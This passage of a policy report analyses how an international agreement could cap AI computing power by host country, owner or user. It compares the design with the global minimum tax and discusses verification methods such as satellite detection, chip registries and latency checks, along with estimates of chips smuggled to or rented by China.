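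Nobody can therefore say whether the 7% limit would have kept data centers out of Johor. The episode does show that the ceilings had little support among the countries they applied to, which had not agreed to them and saw richer countries exempted. Members of a treaty would have consented to their caps, but countries outside it would not have, and they would probably raise the same objections to a share limit on what members' firms may build there.

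### The minimum tax and the order of claims

The host-first rule closely resembles the global minimum tax, which a growing number of countries have applied since 2024. The tax sets a minimum rate of 15% for multinational groups with revenue above €750 million. A group that earns €100 million in a country where it pays only 5% owes another €10 million. The host country can collect this through a top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country may collect the money, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates may do so. A group therefore saves little by moving profit to a tax haven when another government will collect the difference.

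Hosts have a strong reason to adopt their own top-up tax, since the company pays either way. Dozens quickly did so to get the first claim on the revenue, according to the Fair Tax Foundation's *The global minimum tax is bruised but very much alive and kicking*. The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026) reports that Ireland expects €5 billion from the tax in 2027 and about €3 billion a year in the longer term. Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls, despite earlier fears that companies would leave, according to a Financial Times report cited in Speck's *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (2026).

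The tax raised €79 billion to €109 billion (about $90 billion to $124 billion) in its first year, or 2.4% to 3.4% of the world's corporate tax receipts, according to Euronext's *OECD says global minimum tax boosted revenue, not job losses*. That is well short of the $155 billion to $192 billion a year once forecast by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which coordinates the tax. Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the costs strikingly large for such modest revenue. Michel (2026) also notes in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* that only about 55 of some 140 jurisdictions have begun to apply the tax, which probably explains part of the shortfall.

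So far companies don't seem to have cut back because of the global minimum tax. *MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax*, a study published by the OECD, compared groups just above the €750 million threshold with groups just below it. Those above paid an effective tax rate one to two percentage points higher after the tax began, but the OECD (2026) found no statistically significant fall in their investment or employment. This evidence has a serious gap for the siting of data centers because the study used figures for whole corporate groups. A company that closed a plant in Ireland and opened one in Texas would look as if it had changed nothing. The study also covers only one year, and groups near the threshold are small compared with Microsoft or Amazon.

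The forecast for profit shifting is more relevant, because shifting profit on paper resembles selling chips on paper. The OECD's model predicts that profit shifting will fall by 22.6% to 44.6%, according to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026). If that is right, even a rule with two backup claimants would leave more than half of the shifting in place.

Another difference would make the host-first rule weaker than the tax. A host that claims its top-up tax receives money, but a host that claims a chip under a cap only loses room, so N has no reason to claim the chips that A's firms own there. Selling places under the caps could give N a reason. If A charged $11,000 per chip and A's firms kept 100,000 chips in N, A's treasury would receive $1.1 billion. If N joined, counted the chips itself and charged the same price, N would receive that money instead. But this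 works only if members sell places rather than give them away, and N would have to weigh the money against accepting a cap of its own.

In January 2026 the 147 members of the negotiating group agreed to a large exception to the tax. It exempts corporate groups with an American parent from the charge that the parent's country collects and from the backstop charge in other countries. Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026) explains the justification, which was that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. The exception is open to any country whose tax system qualifies, but on January 5 only the United States did, according to RSM, an accounting network. Host countries can still charge American groups their own top-up taxes, according to Mondaq's *OECD Inclusive Framework Reaches Agreement on Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package*.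 The OECD is due to finish a review by 2029 that might lead to changes, according to the law firm Skadden (2026).

The OECD still expects $91 billion to $155 billion a year with the exception in place, because so many host countries charge first. A similar exception would weaken a chip agreement far more. If A persuaded the others not to count its firms' chips in outside countries, A's count under the host-first rule would fall from 100 to 90, and its firms could build in N without limit. That would put A's firms, but not C's, back under the plain host rule. American companies may own close to nine-tenths of the world's AI compute, so an exception for them would exempt most of the chips that the owner's side of the rule is meant to count.

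### What a combined rule would cost

Counting a chip against both the host's and the owner's caps discourages firms from building in other member countries. If a place under the cap costs $11,000 per chip in country A and $5,000 in country B, a firm from A would pay $11,000 per chip to build at home and $16,000 to build in B. The site in B would have to be worth $5,000 more per chip than one in A, even if the two countries trust each other completely. Poorer members would be hurt most, since they have few firms of their own to build data centers if foreign firms stay at home.

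The owner's country and the host country could instead each count half of a shared chip, and the owner's country would count all of it if the host is outside. A would then count 110, B 20 and C 80, for the correct total of 210. A's firms would free half a unit of A's allowance for each unit they built in B instead of at home. The host-first rule also avoids double counting and doesn't put B at a disadvantage, but it lets A's firms use all of B's spare allowance unless the two countries share a ceiling.

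Share limits are hardest on countries outside the agreement, including those that attract data centers only because they have cheap, clean power. The 7% limit would apply to a site in N even if it opened two years before any site in A. That may be an acceptable loss if the agreement is meant to keep computing where inspectors can reach it, but if it is meant only to limit the total, the restriction gains nothing, because the owner count already includes those chips.

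All four designs give A some responsibility for machines in N, where A's inspectors can't enter without N's consent. N might forbid A's companies to report what they own there. Since 1996, the EU has barred its companies from complying with certain American sanctions, and a firm subject to two conflicting laws like these has to break one of them. N could also object if A ordered a data center in N to shut down while N's hospitals were using it. A user rule would go further by making A responsible for machines that are neither in A nor owned by its firms.

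A stricter count may also lead to looser caps. If the agreement counts chips toward both the host's and the owner's caps, A is 20 units over and would probably refuse to sign unless its cap rose to 120. The extra 20 units would cover chips that A's firms own in B, which B also counts. Once the agreement was in force, A's firms could sell those chips to B's companies, lowering A's count to 100, and then build 20 new units at home. The world would have 235 units instead of 215, and every member would still be within its cap. To prevent this, an agreement that counts chips twice would have to lower a country's cap whenever its firms sold chips that another member already counted.

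The host-first rule requires less at the start, because A and C are exactly at their caps and B is below its own. It also gives members a reason to recruit other countries. If N joined, the 30 units that A's and C's firms own there would move to N's count, freeing 10 places for A and 20 for C. Both might therefore offer N a generous cap to persuade it to join. With a cap of 60, N could host its current 35 units and sell the other 25 places to firms that had run out of room at home.

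## Whether inspectors could see a move, and when counting starts

None of these rules can deter a move that inspectors can't detect. A host rule requires inspectors to know where chips are, an owner rule requires them to know who owns the chips, and a user rule requires them to know who rents them. Under a host rule, the agreement allows a firm to build in N, so the firm has no reason to hide the move. Inspectors have to find chips that are still in A but missing from A's count.

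### Locating the chips

Large data centers are hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable detection by satellite at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. That figure comes from one test of image-recognition software, which found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed the four below, though intelligence agencies may do better. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers or large chillers, which few other buildings that small have. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container.

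Electricity records help too, because a data center draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. Governments could share these records more readily than other intelligence, according to the draft agreement *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, nevertheless advise against relying on the search for secret data centers. They think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips, which draws about 6 megawatts, as much power as 5,500 American homes. Twenty such clusters might together train one large model, so each one matters to an agreement that limits training.

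The same clusters matter less for a national count. The figures in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, and twenty hidden clusters of 5,000 H100s would add less than 6% to that. They would matter more in a small country, where a single hidden cluster would have been a tenth of the AI Diffusion Rule's allocation of about 50,000 H100s.

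Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory, since fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced ones. Each chip would go into a registry, and its owner would have to report every sale and move. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to the accounting countries already do for nuclear material and rates it feasible in the near term.

Inspectors would then need to check only a random sample of the chips listed for each site. If 5% were missing, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time:

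1 − (1 − 0.05)^60 ≈ 0.95

Inspectors enforcing export controls look for missing chips. Under a cap, they would also have to look for extra ones, because a country gains by having more chips than it declares. If the registry were complete, an extra chip in one country would be missing from wherever the registry lists it. The agreement could count a missing chip toward the last country known to have had it, which would give governments a reason to keep the registry up to date.

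Inspectors can also miss a move during a site visit. American prosecutors allege that smugglers in one case used non-working replicas to stand in for servers that had already gone to China. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) therefore want inspectors to check that the machines run.

N might not let inspectors in. If A's firms say they have shipped 10 units there, other members need a way to confirm it from outside. One method is to time a chip's replies to a server in a known place. Light in optical fiber takes 2 milliseconds to travel 125 miles and back, so a chip that replies within that time can be no farther away. Avellar and Grunewald cite a cost of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a worldwide network of such servers. Nvidia is developing a version of this method for its Blackwell chips.

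Locating chips by how quickly they reply works only for chips that are installed and connected, and a determined owner could distort the timing. A slow reply is weak evidence of a chip's location, because networks add their own delays. Near a border, even a fast reply may be too imprecise to distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in Johor, Malaysia, although the two would count toward different host countries.

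### Identifying owners and users

Outsiders know more about who owns AI chips than about where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that Epoch AI has traced 78% of the world's frontier AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to an owner, but has found the sites of only 15%. The comparison exaggerates the difference because Epoch AI looked only for large sites. Its ownership figures also show who bought the chips rather than who has them now.

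Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.1 million to China without naming the companies. The rest belong to smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

Outside estimates are imprecise even for a well-known company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million. An inspection agency could ask Google for the exact number, but an answer from a shell company set up to conceal its owner would be less reliable.

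Exporters can screen buyers by searching corporate filings for hidden links to other companies. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as moderately effective, but it works only at the time of purchase. A later sale changes nothing visible at the building, and the paperwork may be false. Many chips also reach their owners through small resellers around the world. An owner rule would therefore need an ongoing duty to report sales, with penalties for both buyer and seller.

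*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and having them rent computing power from cloud companies instead. This would make the chips' location and ownership easier to check, but more chips would be used by someone other than their owner.

The best record of who uses a chip is usually the cloud company's customer list, which outsiders can't see. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms, and none would say. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes how to work around such gaps for OpenAI by converting the power capacity available to the company into a number of chips, based on the mix of chip models Nvidia sold that year. This method can't work for a developer whose power capacity is also unknown.

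Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* supports a law that would make cloud companies verify their customers and report them to the US government. Both the Biden and Trump administrations have proposed such a requirement. Avellar and Grunewald add that outside auditors could check how much computing power each customer receives, though nobody yet does this for export controls and cloud companies would find it fairly intrusive.

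### How far off a national count could be

Estimates for China show how large the errors might be. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of almost 300,000. Epoch AI lowers this figure because some allegations may be wrong, then scales it up by assuming that 10% to 80% of smuggling has been uncovered. The middle value, 25%, is based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

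The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which ranges from about 200 to 12,000. The median estimate is 530,000 chips for the first method and 700,000 for the second. The two methods are not fully independent, because they share some cases, but they make a total far below 290,000 unlikely.

Estimates of how much computing power Chinese firms rent vary much more. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. For the upper bound, she started with the 20 million sold from 2022 to 2025 and removed sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services, which left 16 million. She then subtracted what the leading American AI developers use, which left about 11 million, and lowered this to 9 million after looking more closely at the smaller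 owners. Chinese firms could rent that much only if almost nobody else rented any. The lower bound comes from reported deals, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it.

ChinaTalk estimates 1.03 million, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, based on known clusters abroad and an allowance for unreported ones. Its total for China, including rentals, is 2.8 million. Nick Corvino reached the same total for ChinaTalk by estimating how much Chinese developers need, but warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to match.

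ChinaTalk also estimates that China has 460,000 H100-equivalents from legal imports and 904,000 from its own chip makers. The table adds Epoch AI's smuggling estimates to these figures. It then adds the rental estimates to the total based on the median smuggling estimate. The dates don't match exactly, so the percentages are approximate.

| Computing power missing from China's count | Amount missing | Full count | Share missed |
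|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips, low | 0.29 million | 1.65 million | 18% |
| Smuggled chips, median | 0.66 million | 2.02 million | 33% |
| Smuggled chips, high | 1.6 million | 2.96 million | 54% |
| Rented chips, King's low figure | 0.67 million | 2.69 million | 25% |
| Rented chips, ChinaTalk's median | 1.03 million | 3.05 million | 34% |
| Rented chips, King's upper bound | 9 million | 11.02 million | 82% |

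If inspectors missed a third of a country's chips, they could overlook a clear violation. In the four-country example, C would have 90 units at home instead of the 60 on record, putting it over its cap of 80 under the host rule.

Smuggled chips would distort the count under any of the three rules. They could also cause a second error if a chip that was supposed to go to Malaysia is still on Malaysia's count. The very wide range for rented chips matters only if negotiators choose to count by user.

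If China joined the agreement, inspectors might learn about some of the smuggled chips. Epoch AI notes that selling them is not illegal within China, so Chinese owners might declare them if the United States promised not to penalize anyone for it. But China's government would have to want a higher count, or at least fear that inspectors would find the chips anyway.

### Moves made before counting starts

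Firms would probably know about a cap long before it applied, because a treaty could take years to negotiate and ratify. By contrast, BIS filed its November 2026 rule only three days before the rule took effect.

Even that rule was not a complete surprise. Reuters reported on November 12, four days before the filing, that Chinese firms were trying to reserve Nvidia chips abroad. The story, carried in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), relies on three unnamed people and describes plans more than completed deals. A major Chinese cloud company had discussed whether to reserve capacity, and some companies had contacted data center operators. The sources said firms feared that a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive would help the Remote Access Security Act pass Congress, but they did not mention the BIS rule.

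News of the rule was out by November 14. *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* (황, 2026), a Korean news report, cites a report by The Information that new license requirements would cover seven countries, including Norway and South Africa. The final list left out those two, while the limits on rentals applied everywhere. A firm that relied on the early reports could have prepared for a rule that differed from the final one.

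It isn't yet known whether anyone signed a contract in time. Firms that waited now face a harder market. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, summarizes a CNBC report that sellers have refused to supply specialized AI cloud companies that rent any capacity to Chinese customers. That is stricter than the rule, which exempts small rentals.

Earlier export controls show how much a buyer can gain by acting before a deadline. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms bought about 198,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States restricted them in October 2022. The firms bought 237,000 of the weaker A800 and H800 chips over the following year, and then 1.5 million H20s before April 2025. They kept these chips when later restrictions took effect. By ChinaTalk's figures, the legal purchases make up about a quarter of the computing power in China,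 although nobody knows how much of the buying was done in anticipation of a ban.

How much firms could do before a cap took effect would depend on whether it counted chips by host country or by owner. Under a host rule, a year's notice is too short to plan and build a typical site, which takes at least 22 months in the Carnegie model, but firms could still send chips to foreign sites already under construction. Under an owner rule, firms would need only a buyer and financing to transfer ownership. GDS's stake in DayOne fell from an expected 56% to below 36% in nine months, and a sale of chips alone should be quicker.

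### A past date, a phase-in or an exemption

Suppose members announce an owner rule a year before it starts. If the rule counts only who owns the chips on the starting day, A's firms can bring A under its cap by selling 20 units the day before and leasing them back.

A baseline date in the past would prevent this. If members counted chips by who owned them before the announcement, the 20 units would still count toward A. The United States' 2004 law on corporate inversions similarly covered companies that inverted after March 4, 2003, more than a year and a half before the law passed. Companies that had moved to Bermuda earlier kept their new status. A past date would also affect firms that sold chips for ordinary business reasons, and some of them would probably sue.

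Members could use the same date to set the caps. If each country's cap depended on its count on a future date, governments would rush to acquire chips before then. Using a past date removes that incentive, but the count soon becomes outdated. At the recent growth rate of 3.3 times a year, last year's count covers only 30% of today's chips. Members could avoid this by using the old count to set each country's share of the total and negotiating the total separately.

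With a phase-in, A's cap could fall from 120 to 100 over four years, by 5 a year. If A's chips last five years and are evenly spread in age, 24 units wear out each year, so A's firms could comply by replacing only 19 of them. They wouldn't have to switch off working chips or sell them by a single deadline. But under a host rule, a phase-in would also give firms time to build in N, unless members refused to supply it with chips, because building takes less than four years in every country in the Carnegie model.

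An exemption for existing chips would be the easiest for companies to accept and would reward early movers most. A's 120 units would not count, so its firms could add another 100. If they rushed to install 30 more before the deadline, those would be exempt too. An exemption for individual chips would at least end after five years, when they would all have worn out.

Exempting whole sites would leave far more computing power uncounted. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing power per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. If a firm replaced all its chips after four years, the same building and power supply could therefore support about 6.5 times as much computing power (1.6⁴). An exemption for rental contracts could also last for years, since Chinese customers' contracts in Southeast Asia run for five to seven years. The United States gave such rental services just 90 days.

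Counting from a past date or exempting existing chips would require proof of which chips existed on a given day and who had them. Otherwise, firms could pass off new chips as old ones. Scher and Thiergart urge governments to start tracking chips before there is any agreement to enforce. Negotiators could then choose a past date with reliable records. If computing power kept growing at its recent rate, about 70% of the world's total would be in chips registered at the factory a year after the registry started.
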